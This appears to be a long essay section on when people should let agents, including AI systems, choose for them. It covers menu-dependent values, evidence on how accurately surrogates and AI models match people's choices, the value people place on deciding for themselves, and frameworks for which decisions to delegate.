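An agent may also be able to do things that the principal can't, which Herrmann and colleagues call the agent's reach. In their example, Alice gets one of three boxes at random. She opens it if its expected value is at least zero, which earns her 0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and values, but he might also get one of two better boxes, including one that always contains 5, so he averages 1.9. Even if he charged her a fee of 1 each time, she would do better by letting him choose.

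An agent's reach, meaning the set of options open to him, can outweigh misalignment much worse than his taking a fee. If his worst option is better for Alice than her own best one, she should delegate even if he is trying to hurt her. Reach can also work against her, because an AI system might be able to manipulate people or might get drawn into high-stakes automated negotiations that she would never have faced. The decisions it has to make may then be worse than the ones she would have had to make herself.

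Suppose an agent choosing for a person shares her values and knows at least as much as she does. If he has all her options plus a new one, then in this framework the new option can't hurt her, because he doesn't have to choose it.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both principal and agent maximise expected utility and that each outcome has the same utility on every menu, which rules out menu-dependent values. They accept that this rarely holds in practice, and say that neural networks in particular may have cyclical preferences or behave differently in different contexts. They defend the assumption partly by arguing that if broad delegation to a transparent, rational agent is hard to justify, broad delegation to an opaque one can only be harder to justify. This is a good defence of the theorem about delegating every decision, which is a warning, but not of the more encouraging result about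 reach, because wider reach could be less valuable without the assumption.

In a made-up example that isn't from the paper, a woman's only option for the evening is to stay in with a novel, which is worth 5 to her. Her agent could also get her a concert ticket, worth 4, but once the concert is available, staying in is worth only 3.

| | Staying in | Concert | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| She arranges her own evening | 5 | not available | 5 |
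| Her agent arranges it | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The agent knows exactly what each option is worth to her, shares her goals and picks the better option, but she is still worse off by 1 than if she had never asked.

Comparison data would not show the loss. She prefers the concert when offered both evenings, so a reward model trained on her choices would score the concert higher. A developer using that model would conclude that the agent had improved her evening.

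Herrmann and colleagues' rule for delegating can still give the right answer, because it covers cases where the agent faces a worse set of decisions than the principal does. But the principal has to value staying in at 3 when she evaluates the agent's menu and at 5 when she evaluates her own. If the agent chose from the same menu she would have had, menu dependence would not affect this calculation, since the same values would apply whoever chose. So she needs to ask whether delegating changes the menu, as well as whether the agent is accurate and aligned.

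Describing the outcomes more fully would restore fixed utilities, as it does for the guest who leaves the last apple. But the theorem about delegating every decision assumes that acts can be combined freely, and the outcome "staying in with nothing else on offer" can't appear on a menu that includes the concert.

### When a smaller menu is worth having

Research on temptation has examined why people may prefer fewer options. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes someone who decides in the morning where to have lunch. She wants the vegetarian dish but knows she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime, so she may prefer a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food to one that serves both.

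Someone without such cravings judges a menu by its best item, and adding a hamburger she won't order makes no difference to her. Gul and Pesendorfer give every option two values: u, how good it is when it is the only thing available, and v, how tempting it is. The value of a menu is then

the highest u(x) + v(x) on the menu − the highest v(y) on the menu

She picks the option with the highest u + v, and loses utility if something else on the menu is more tempting. If the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 1 and v = 3, then the vegetarian dish alone is worth 5 and the hamburger alone is worth 1. With both on the menu, she picks the vegetarian dish because its total is 5 and the hamburger's is 4, but resisting the hamburger reduces the value of lunch by 3, to 2.

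The same formula applies to the woman with the novel. Staying in has u = 5 and v = 0, and the concert has u = 4 and v = 2. With both available, she chooses the concert because its u + v is 6, compared with 5 for staying in, and the menu is worth 6 − 2 = 4. If she stayed in anyway, she would get 5 − 2 = 3.

If temptation is the cause, she may want an agent more. An agent that orders her lunch in the morning, or picks the restaurant, can spare her the craving and get her the full 5. It could also never mention the concert. But hiding the concert works less well if staying in lost value for another reason. Perhaps her sister is performing, and it would be unkind to stay home when she could get a ticket. Keeping quiet about the ticket might spare her feelings, but she would still have missed a concert she could have gone to. So the agent has to know why the extra option matters before it can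 tell whether to hide it, use it or avoid acquiring it.

Gul and Pesendorfer's theory covers only some menu effects. It requires Set Betweenness, which means that combining two menus never gives a result better than both or worse than both. They acknowledge that temptations might add up, in which case a menu with cake and chips could be worse than a menu with only one of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the condition rules out plausible and interesting forms of temptation. Set Betweenness also excludes cases like the hunger striker's, where an option that nobody takes makes another one better.

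Extra options can also leave someone worse off without changing the value of any option. Villiger considers someone who stops searching as soon as she finds something good enough. Suppose she would accept any restaurant worth at least 5 and knows of two, worth 9 and 7. If she looks at them in random order, she gets 8 on average. If an AI system then finds two more, worth 5 each, her average falls to 6.5. The system can prevent this by putting the restaurants she would like most at the top of the list, but reordering the options wouldn't help the woman with the novel.

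A principal can also delegate but limit what the agent may choose. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies a principal who knows that her agent is biased but has no reliable idea of which circumstances will arise. She picks the rule that minimises her largest possible regret. The best rule has a random element and lets the agent choose either a default or any decision in a range separated from the default by a gap. A firm might let employees book the standard £100 hotel or any hotel from £150 to £250, but nothing between £100 and £150.

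Economists usually recommend such limits to stop an agent from serving his own interests. With menu-dependent values, a principal could have reason to limit even an agent who shares her interests perfectly. That reason depends on the limit actually removing the option. If the agent could get the concert ticket but has been told not to, the woman might still feel that she was turning it down.

### Checking an agent's recommendations

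Unlike the agent discussed so far, the AI agent that Kops and Tsakas (2026) study in *Choice via AI* may misunderstand the menu. In their example, someone asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature. She means papers in economics journals, but the agent interprets "economics" more broadly and recommends one from a political science journal.

In their model, the agent has one fixed ranking of all the options. It forms its own reading of each menu, which may leave out available options or include unavailable ones, and recommends the option it ranks highest in that reading. The principal sees only the recommendations. The one restriction is that adding options to a menu never removes anything from the agent's reading of it.

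Under this restriction, recommendations reveal part of the agent's ranking. If the agent recommends steak from a small menu, steak must be in its reading of that menu, and therefore in its reading of any larger menu that contains the small one. If it then recommends salmon from the larger menu, it must rank salmon above steak. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits the model exactly when rankings inferred this way never form a cycle.

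An agent can pass this test without ranking the options as the principal does. Suppose a diner likes salmon best, then steak, then frog legs. Her agent recommends salmon whenever it is on the menu and steak whenever it isn't. On every menu of two or three of these dishes, it recommends the one she likes best. But the agent might rank frog legs first and never recommend them because it never registers that they are available.

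Kops and Tsakas suggest that if an agent errs only because it misreads menus, training it to read them correctly could fully solve the problem. But this agent would start ordering frog legs if it read menus better, which would make things worse.

One-item menus reveal the fault because they test whether the agent recognises each option. If frog legs are the only dish, this agent recommends steak, which the kitchen doesn't have. If it had recommended the frog legs, we would know that it recognises them, and its choice of steak when both are available would show that it ranks steak higher.

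A stronger condition lets an observer work out both the agent's ranking and its readings of the menus. The agent's reading of one menu must contain its reading of another only when the first menu contains the second. Kops and Tsakas prove that the agent can then misread menus only by swapping the names of options, as if it consistently took "salmon" to mean steak, "steak" to mean frog legs and "frog legs" to mean salmon. An observer can identify the swaps from the agent's choices on one-item menus and then infer its ranking from its other choices. The principal can check that ranking against her own, although the agent may still recommend dishes that aren't on the menu.

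If the agent also stops swapping names, it reads every menu correctly. Kops and Tsakas show that its recommendations then satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual economic standard of rationality. Under this axiom, if the agent ever chooses x when y is available, it must never choose y when x is available.

This is a sensible test for the principal they have in mind, who has a fixed ranking of her own. But an agent ordering for the diner who takes the frog legs as a sign of a good kitchen would fail it by recommending what he wants, which is salmon from the two-dish menu and steak from the three-dish menu. An agent that faithfully followed the apple guest's choices would fail too.

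If the diner's agent recommends steak when steak is the only dish, it fails even the weaker test, which allows for misreading. It switches to salmon when salmon is added to the menu, so it must rank salmon above steak. It switches back to steak when frog legs are added too, so it must rank steak above salmon. The agent read every menu correctly and served the diner well, but an observer would conclude that no fixed ranking could explain its behaviour, however badly it read the menu. An agent that ignored the frog legs and always ordered salmon when it could would pass both tests.

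An agent that copied the flustered diner's orders would also fail both tests, so failing them doesn't show whether an agent is serving someone well.

The agent with the concert ticket passes because its recommendations fit a fixed ranking with the concert on top. It recommends the concert whenever that is available, and staying in when that is the only option. But these recommendations don't show that the woman would rather the agent had never been able to get the ticket. To discover that, someone would have to ask her in advance to choose between a menu with only staying in and a menu with both options. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner makes this kind of choice when she picks a restaurant in the morning.

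## How accurately do agents choose for other people?

Whether to let someone choose for you depends partly on how often he chooses what you would. Researchers can measure this by having an agent choose for a person, or predict her choice, and calculating the match rate, the share of cases in which his answer agrees with hers. Most of the evidence on human agents comes from medicine, where someone often has to decide for a patient who can't.

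### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, doctors in the United States usually turn to a surrogate, either someone the patient picked in advance or her next of kin. The surrogate's job is to make the decision the patient would have made.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation if they could no longer decide for themselves, for example because they were in a coma after a major stroke. They then separately asked the surrogates to predict the patients' answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Surrogates chosen by the patients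 were no more accurate than next of kin.

Surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient did no better either. Some small studies found that discussion helped. In one with 60 pairs, included in a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about her values. But in *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, the only apparent effect of such discussions was that surrogates less often said they didn't know what the patient wanted. If so, talking may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

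The 68% measures how well surrogates predict what a patient says, while conscious, that she would want. It doesn't tell us how often they choose what an unconscious patient wants, because nobody can ask her. In a follow-up paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have to take in complicated medical facts. The patient may also be wrong about what she would want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients made unpredictable changes to their preferences about end-of-life care.

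The same article claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That seems hard to square with 68%, but a high match rate can hide very poor judgment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs about a clot-dissolving drug and several alternatives to it. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. We can compare their results with the share of patients who gave the more common answer to each question:

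| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates who predicted correctly | Patients who gave the more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| The drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| The drug or an ordinary randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| The drug or an adaptive trial, whose design changes as results come in | 49% | 58% |

Guessing the more common answer for every patient would have been more accurate than the surrogates' predictions on every question. Of the five patients who would have refused the drug when the alternative was no treatment, only one had a surrogate who predicted the refusal. The researchers also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.18 for the first question to −0.02 for the last.

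This shows that a match rate means little until we know how well someone could do without knowing the patient. It doesn't show that surrogates know nothing about the patient, since few relatives have ever discussed adaptive trials with them.

### Predicting from people like the patient

If a stranger can do as well as a relative, perhaps a statistical rule can too. Shalowitz and colleagues tried a very simple one, based on surveys of what Americans generally want. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and won't want it otherwise. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so for those they used whether her prospects were described positively or negatively.

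The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates 78.4% in the same scenarios. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the comparison left out harder scenarios. The rule used no information about the individual patient, so adding details such as age or religion might improve it.

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, this idea became a formal proposal in 2014, when Annette Rid and David Wendler described a patient preference predictor. They suggested surveying many people about their characteristics, values and treatment preferences, then using the results to predict what an incapacitated patient would want.

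*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports what it calls the first proof of concept for using machine learning to predict patients' preferences. It used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6% on people who weren't in the training data.

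Predicting someone's choice more accurately than their partner does is an achievement, but the model only had to predict one yes-or-no answer. If 65% of people want resuscitation, for example, guessing yes for everyone is right 65% of the time, and using the model's details about each person raises accuracy by less than six percentage points.

A more recent idea is to fine-tune a language model on a patient's digital footprint so that it can imitate her in particular. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that if the patient's records show what she would want, the surrogate can read them directly, with more context than the model would preserve. The paper adds that if they don't, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but at best it will reflect what people like her tend to want.

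The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of many weak clues. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied people's choices about who should receive a donated kidney. A small neural network fitted to 20 of a respondent's choices predicted about 82% of their other choices, or 76% in a version that allowed for indecision. A relative could not easily have done this by reading the 20 choices. But the study also supports Marchegiani's doubts about language models. Language models given the same 20 choices as examples showed little or no systematic improvement in their predictions.

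### Showing an agent or telling it

People who can still speak for themselves can tell an agent what they want, but they may leave things out. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington might get one with a bad layover, because she didn't think to rule it out. She could instead show the agent which flights she has chosen before.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared these two methods using lotteries. Each of 267 American adults first chose between 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, such as one in which a lottery paying $4 or $2 competed with one that paid $3 or $1 and was less likely to pay its higher prize. Five were hard, such as a choice between these:

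- a 25% chance of $3.85 and a 75% chance of $1.90
- a 50% chance of $4.70 and a 50% chance of $0.80

The other six pairs tested for patterns that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, which shouldn't change the person's preference under expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk.

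Subjects then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on this and could look back at their 13 choices. The agent's selections could determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to write good instructions. Finally, subjects chose a lottery from each of 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to grade the agents.

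Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, the subject's first 13 choices, and gave another copy only the written instructions. The match rates on the new pairs were:

| What the agent received | Easy pairs | Allais pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices | 99% | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| Written instructions | 95% | 66% | 67% | 71% |

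Random guessing would match 50% of the choices. Some of the gain over that required no knowledge of the subject, because almost anyone would pick the same lottery from an easy pair. Two past choices were enough to do as well as the instructions. A standard economic formula did about as well as the language model, matching 75% of the choices. Ellis and Huang fitted it to each subject's choices to estimate how much risk the subject would accept.

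About half of the subjects got a better match when they showed the agent their choices, about a quarter got a better match when they gave it instructions, and about a quarter did equally well with both.

The subjects' instructions seem to have been the weak point. An agent that read them reproduced only 70% of the subject's first 13 choices, even though the subject could see those choices while writing. When Claude wrote a description from the same 13 choices, an agent using it matched 80% of them and 73% of the new ones. Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as the subjects' instructions, but length may not fully explain the difference. Descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 worked no better than the subjects' own instructions.

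Subjects who showed more of the Allais patterns were harder to predict. For those who showed none, the two agents scored about 78% and 77%. For those who showed all four that the test could detect, the agent with past choices scored 67% and the one with instructions scored 61%. The evidence that such people gain more from showing their choices is fairly weak statistically, but the effect makes sense. A tendency to switch when all the chances shrink is harder to write down than "pick the one with the higher average", especially for someone who hasn't noticed that she does it. The same may be true of menu effects, since the diner who gets flustered by long menus could warn an agent only if he knew this about himself.

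An agent given both the choices and the instructions had a match rate of 72%, significantly below the 74% for an agent given only the choices. In about a quarter of cases, the instructions and the choices pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in two-thirds of those cases, even though the choices were the better guide. When GPT-5.4 decided the same cases, it followed the choices 60% of the time, which raised the match rate in those cases from 52% to 59%.

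Claude may have been right to do this. Someone who gambled earlier and then writes "don't gamble with my money" may be correcting herself. In this experiment, the subjects' later choices were closer to their earlier choices than to what they wrote, but that would also happen if they kept making the same mistake.

### Do people know which agent to trust?

Before seeing the new lotteries, each subject in Ellis and Huang's experiment had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Most picked the agent they believed was better, but their beliefs were often wrong. The share who picked the agent that later did better was not significantly above 50%.

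This judgment was difficult because the average lead of three percentage points is less than half a question out of 13. Subjects also greatly overestimated how much the agents differed, which is more worrying because someone who thinks one agent is far better has little reason to check.

People also misjudge what an AI system will do when it knows nothing about them. In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*) asked 300 people to make nine choices about gambling, waiting for money, sharing it and playing simple games. The subjects then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot already in wide use, would choose on average for a human user. They could read the instructions the chatbot had received, and they earned a bonus if they came within 10%.

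| Problem | People's average choice | GPT-4o's average choice | People's average prediction for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 12 | 36 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 49 | 32 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 64 | 33 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 10% | 51% |

He and colleagues call the error in this table anthropomorphic projection, meaning that people expect the AI system to choose much as people do. They measure it on a scale where 0 means the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 means it equals the AI system's choice. The nine problems scored between 0.08 and 0.20. These scores slightly overstate the predictions' accuracy, because the scale uses only distances and ignores direction. In the first row, people predicted that GPT-4o would bet more than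 they did, but it bet much less, and the problem still scored 0.15.

The other error is self-projection, in which people expect the AI system to choose as they would. In the version where the stranger receives double, a subject who gave 10 tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 5 more. Across the nine problems, predictions differed by 0.15 to 0.49 for each unit of difference in the subjects' own choices. The chatbot had no information about who it was choosing for, so nothing justified these differences between predictions.

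Subjects might have remembered their own answers and repeated them as predictions. To check, He and colleagues included a tenth problem, about sharing 200 tokens, in which subjects predicted the chatbot's choice without having faced the problem themselves. Subjects who had been generous in the other sharing problems predicted a more generous chatbot, while their gambling choices were only weakly related to their predictions.

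Subjects with more experience of AI systems weren't noticeably better at this. In a follow-up, 300 new subjects projected their own choices onto other humans about as strongly, but their average predictions about humans were considerably more accurate.

These errors could lead people to delegate too much. In the theory that accompanies the experiment, they can even make an improvement to an AI system harmful. Suppose a woman's own guess at the right decision is typically off by 1, and investigating further wouldn't be worthwhile. An AI system is off by 5.1, but she notices only a fifth of its error, the top of the range in the experiment. She expects it to be off by 1.02, so she decides for herself. An improved version is off by 4.9. She expects it to be off by 0.98, so she delegates, and her decision is off by 4.9 instead of the 1 that is typical of her own guess.

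Nobody in the experiment delegated anything, so this remains a prediction. GPT-4o also had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, and newer models' choices may be closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think self-projection will last longer than this mismatch, because people with different tastes will keep making different predictions about the same system. However, an agent that has seen someone's past choices does choose somewhat as she would, so a little self-projection would be accurate for such agents. It is hard to know how much, and a principal who assumes that an agent will choose as she would cannot easily judge whether to trust it completely.

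### What a match rate leaves out

All of these match rates count the person's own choice as the right answer. That works for surrogates, who are meant to decide as the patient would have, but less well for the flustered diner. An agent that orders him steak from the long menu scores a match, while one that orders the salmon he would have enjoyed scores a miss. Ellis and Huang used lotteries partly to avoid this problem, because there are fewer known reasons for what people say they want to differ from what they choose with lotteries than in cases such as being tempted to spend now rather than save.

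A match rate also counts every miss equally. A surrogate's mistake may lead doctors to resuscitate someone who would rather have died, or to let someone die who wanted to live. Another agent may miss only when the person hardly cared which option was chosen. Some of the misses in the lottery experiment were probably of this minor kind, since the agent with past choices got 1% of the easy pairs wrong and 31% of the hard ones.

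Even an agent that knows a person well cannot always match her choices 100% of the time. If she would pick the first lottery in a close pair 70% of the time when offered that pair repeatedly, no agent can expect to match her choice between the two more than 70% of the time.

The most serious gap in this evidence for menu-dependent values is that the surrogates answered yes-or-no questions and the lotteries came in pairs, so neither tested choices among three or more options. The restaurant's second customer chooses pizza over either curry two times in three, but usually orders a curry when all three dishes are on the menu. An agent trained on her pairwise choices will order her the pizza whenever it can. On new choices between the pizza and one curry, it matches her 67% of the time, which is the best any agent could do. On the full menu it matches her 20% of the time, compared with 33% for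 picking a dish at random. For the apple guest, the match rate would fall from 100% with one apple in the basket to zero with two.

A small change to Ellis and Huang's design could test for this. Subjects would choose between pairs of lotteries, as before, and then among three at a time. The match rate would fall even without menu effects, because a choice among three is harder to predict than a choice between two, so the researchers would also need an agent trained on choices among three. If that agent did clearly better than the one trained on pairs, and both had seen equally informative choices, menu effects would be a likely reason.

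A shopping agent usually reads its options from a list, so a test of its accuracy should also shuffle that list. Suppose an agent always picks the first laptop it sees. On a website that puts the most popular laptops at the top, it might match buyers' choices quite often without using any information about them, but it would match them less often if the list were shuffled.

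## Does it matter who makes the selection?

An agent could match a person's choices every time and still serve her badly, because some options are worth more or less to her depending on who picks them. In his 1997 paper on the act of choice, Sen gives the example of a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. She would be delighted if her host led her to it, but if she has to find her own seat, she takes a less comfortable one because she doesn't want to rush for the best.

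Sen uses "chooser dependence" for cases where an outcome's value depends on who selected it. The menu is the same whoever chooses, since the same chairs are on the lawn.

The armchair gains value when somebody else picks it, but other things lose value. If a man lets a program choose his sister's birthday present from her browsing history, the present means less, even if the program picks the same scarf he would have bought. A vow is the extreme case because nobody else can make it for you.

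### What a person's own choices leave out

Suppose the armchair's comfort is worth 10 to the guest and a garden chair's is worth 5, but picking the armchair herself would make her look greedy, which lowers its value to her by 6. If she picks, the armchair is worth 4, so she takes a garden chair every time. If her host picks for her, the armchair is worth the full 10. An agent that learned from her choices would conclude that she prefers garden chairs. If it were seating the guests, it would put her in one, and she would be worse off by 5 than in the armchair.

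More data of the same kind can't correct this. A developer could tell the restaurant's two customers apart by offering them larger menus. But even if she watched the guest choose from every possible set of chairs at a thousand parties, she would see only choices the guest made for herself. If we write the value of x as v(x, menu, chooser), the guest's choices reveal something about v(x, menu, guest), while the agent needs v(x, menu, agent).

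Asking her which chair she would like doesn't quite solve the problem either, because that makes it her choice again, and she will probably say that any chair is fine. Better evidence would be how pleased she looks when someone seats her without asking, or what she says about chairs on an ordinary day. The comparisons used to train reward models partly avoid this problem, because an annotator who calls one answer better isn't taking it for herself in front of other people. The risk is greater for an agent that learns from what people buy, eat and book.

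A guest can accept the armchair from a host without pushing in front of anyone, because the host is seating everybody. If she sends an assistant ahead to claim it, she is at least as greedy as if she had run for it herself. An AI agent that acts only for her is more like the assistant than the host, so even a record of how much she enjoys the chairs that hosts give her could mislead it about which chair to claim.

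Sen also connects chooser dependence with fiduciary responsibility, the duty someone takes on when he chooses on behalf of others. A man may be willing to put his own savings into a friend's new restaurant but have a duty to invest more safely for a child whose inheritance he manages. Someone choosing for another person also can't always copy what that person would choose. If a guest would take a garden chair out of politeness, a good host would still give her a more comfortable one.

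### What will people pay to keep a decision?

If people value deciding for themselves, they should be willing to give up money for it. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, tested this with bets on a quiz, using a design described in their 2012 working paper. Each participant briefly saw ten questions that she would later answer and ten that an anonymous partner would answer, and she estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. She then made a series of choices, each between a bet that paid $20 if she got a certain question right and one that paid $20 if her partner got a different question right.

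By their own estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of these decisions if they had cared only about money. They actually did so in 64.9%. Overconfidence doesn't explain the gap, because the 56.4% already reflects any overconfidence in their estimates. To bet on themselves, they were willing to give up an average of 8% to 15% of what they expected to earn from the bets.

The premium varied a good deal among participants. In the working paper, the most common premium was zero, but more than a quarter of participants would pay something to rely on themselves, and some would pay to rely on their partner. Owens and colleagues also gave some participants more information about the partner's ability and the difficulty of his question, but found little evidence that this reduced the premium.

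However, the participant selected the bet in every case. She was paying for the result to depend on her own performance, which isn't quite the same as paying to make the selection.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, came closer to that. A participant could make the decisions about a project herself or hand them to another person, and more effort by whoever was in charge made success more likely. She stated the minimum effort she would require from the other person to hand them over. At that effort, keeping the decisions and giving them up should have been equally attractive to her, and each amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes.

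Later the researchers showed her the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no project and nobody in charge, and asked her to put a cash value on each. If she had cared only about money, the two values would have been equal. Most participants put a higher value on the lottery that came from handing over the decision, by about 17% on average. They had required a better gamble to make up for giving up the decision.

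A premium like this raises the standard an agent has to meet. If someone values deciding for herself at 12% of the result, an agent whose picks are 10% better leaves her slightly worse off. The premium isn't necessarily a bias. Owens and colleagues point out that losing money through mistaken beliefs clearly makes people worse off, but giving it up to keep control may not. The participants could see their own estimates when they chose their bets, so they weren't confused in the way the flustered diner is.

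Both experiments used another person as the alternative. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites evidence that people dislike others affecting what they earn. If this dislike is the main cause, a program might bother them less than a person would. But the paper also cites an experiment in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could influence the prediction slightly.

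### What do people want AI agents to do?

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each participant read nine short scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

| Area | Average answer |
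|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

People chose to hand over "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. For mental health, 32% of the answers were "none".

Trust had the strongest connection with these answers. After adjusting for the area of life and other factors, each additional point of trust in the AI agent on a five-point scale was associated with wanting it to do about 0.47 points more of the task. People who worried that their life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted it to do less, but by only 0.08 points for each point of worry. How much a task affected someone's long-term wellbeing or identity made no clear difference. That is surprising if people want to keep the choices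 that shape who they are, but the scenarios involved tasks like booking travel and looking for recipes, and none involved a choice as important as whom to marry.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some automation how the system should do the task. They conclude that people often prefer bounded autonomy, in which the AI agent does much of the work and a person keeps authority over important decisions. One respondent wanted the agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

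The evidence for this is limited. About two-thirds of the answers asked the system to help or advise, and about half asked it to carry out the task; some asked for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what it did. The share who want that right is probably higher, since respondents weren't asked about approval directly and may take it for granted. All the scenarios were hypothetical, and 62% of the respondents already had a positive view of AI. The questions were also about whole tasks, which involve more than selecting, so someone who wants help with travel may want the system to fill in the forms but still want to pick the hotel.

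### Better results, permission and taking part

Knowing which choices people want to keep for themselves doesn't settle when deferring to an agent is justified. On the outcome view, you should let an agent choose whenever it will choose better than you, and total trust is a strict version of this. On the permission view, you must also have authorised the agent. On the participation view, some choices lose their value when somebody else makes them, even with your permission.

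Under all three views, an agent may reorder printer paper for someone who has told it to. The views differ when the agent notices that she is running low and, without being asked, buys better paper for less money. On the outcome view, nothing is wrong with this order. Defenders of that view can say that an agent that spends money unasked will eventually buy something she doesn't want, which is a good reason to have a rule against it. But that doesn't explain why she is entitled to object to this purchase, which she likes. On the permission view, she can object because the money was hers. Permission is also easy to give here, because one standing instruction can cover years of paper.

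An unconscious patient can't authorise anything. Suppose she had named her husband as her surrogate, and a program now predicts her treatment choices more accurately than he does. The outcome view favours the program, and the permission view favours her husband. It matters why she named him. If she thought he would know best, she may have been mistaken, since surrogates chosen by patients predict no better than next of kin, and hearing about the program might have changed her mind. But she may have wanted him to decide even if he sometimes got it wrong. A hospital could ask patients why they chose their surrogate when they name one.

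If she named nobody, the permission view gives less guidance, because nobody has her authority. Somebody must still decide, and accuracy seems a reasonable basis for choosing who. The participation view gives no grounds for objecting to delegation itself, because she can't take part, though it might give a reason to prefer someone who loves her over a program.

Chooser dependence also arises when surrogates decide for patients. A patient may have said that she wouldn't want her family to spend their savings on her treatment. Her choice is generous, but her family's wouldn't be if they refused the treatment to keep their savings. They may owe her treatment that she would have turned down. Others would say that the family should respect her wishes regardless, and a program that predicted only what she would say couldn't settle the disagreement.

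The choice of a vocation is the best case for the participation view. Leaving aside Villiger's point that two careers may be on a par, suppose a program can reliably predict that someone would be happier as a physician than as a philosopher, and she agrees to let it decide. This satisfies both the outcome and permission views. Yet she is becoming a physician because the program selected that career, and when the work gets hard she may not be able to say why she is doing it.

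She can still have had help picking the career. Plenty of people go into their parents' trade, or take the first job they are offered, and come to think of it as their own. In an arranged marriage the families may choose the partner, but the couple still make the vows. What seems to matter is that she considers the career at some point and takes it on for reasons she accepts. An agent can propose medicine to her as long as she does the considering herself.

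The outcome view can account for much of this by counting who made the selection as part of the outcome, as Sen's comprehensive outcomes allow. An agent would then need to know how much better or worse a career would be for a person if she hadn't chosen it herself, and the agent can't learn this from her own past choices.

### Sorting decisions in advance

In practice, developers want a rule for which decisions an agent should take. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are We Recommending To?*, propose one based on three factors. The first is how well someone can state her preferences in advance, rather than forming them as she looks at the options. The others are whether a machine can check the quality of the result, and how serious and hard to reverse a mistake would be. Delegation works best, they argue, when preferences are explicit, results are easy to check and the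 stakes are low. The authors work at Spotify, and theirs is a position paper without data. These are some of their examples:

| Decision | Preferences stated | Results checked | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Prepare a morning briefing on AI policy | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
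| Decide what to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Find a dress for a summer wedding | Low | Low | Low | Minimal |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

The examples don't quite follow the rule. Insurance has the same ratings as the briefing except for higher stakes, so it should be less suitable for delegation, yet the table lists it as at least as suitable. The dress and the evening's viewing have identical ratings but different answers. Something else seems to influence these judgments, and for the dress it may be that people like choosing their own clothes.

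Menu-dependent values make the first factor harder to satisfy than it looks. The apple guest could tell an agent "bring me an apple", but this instruction, though explicit, would be wrong whenever only one apple was left. She would have to add the condition about the other guests, which she might not think of until she saw the basket.

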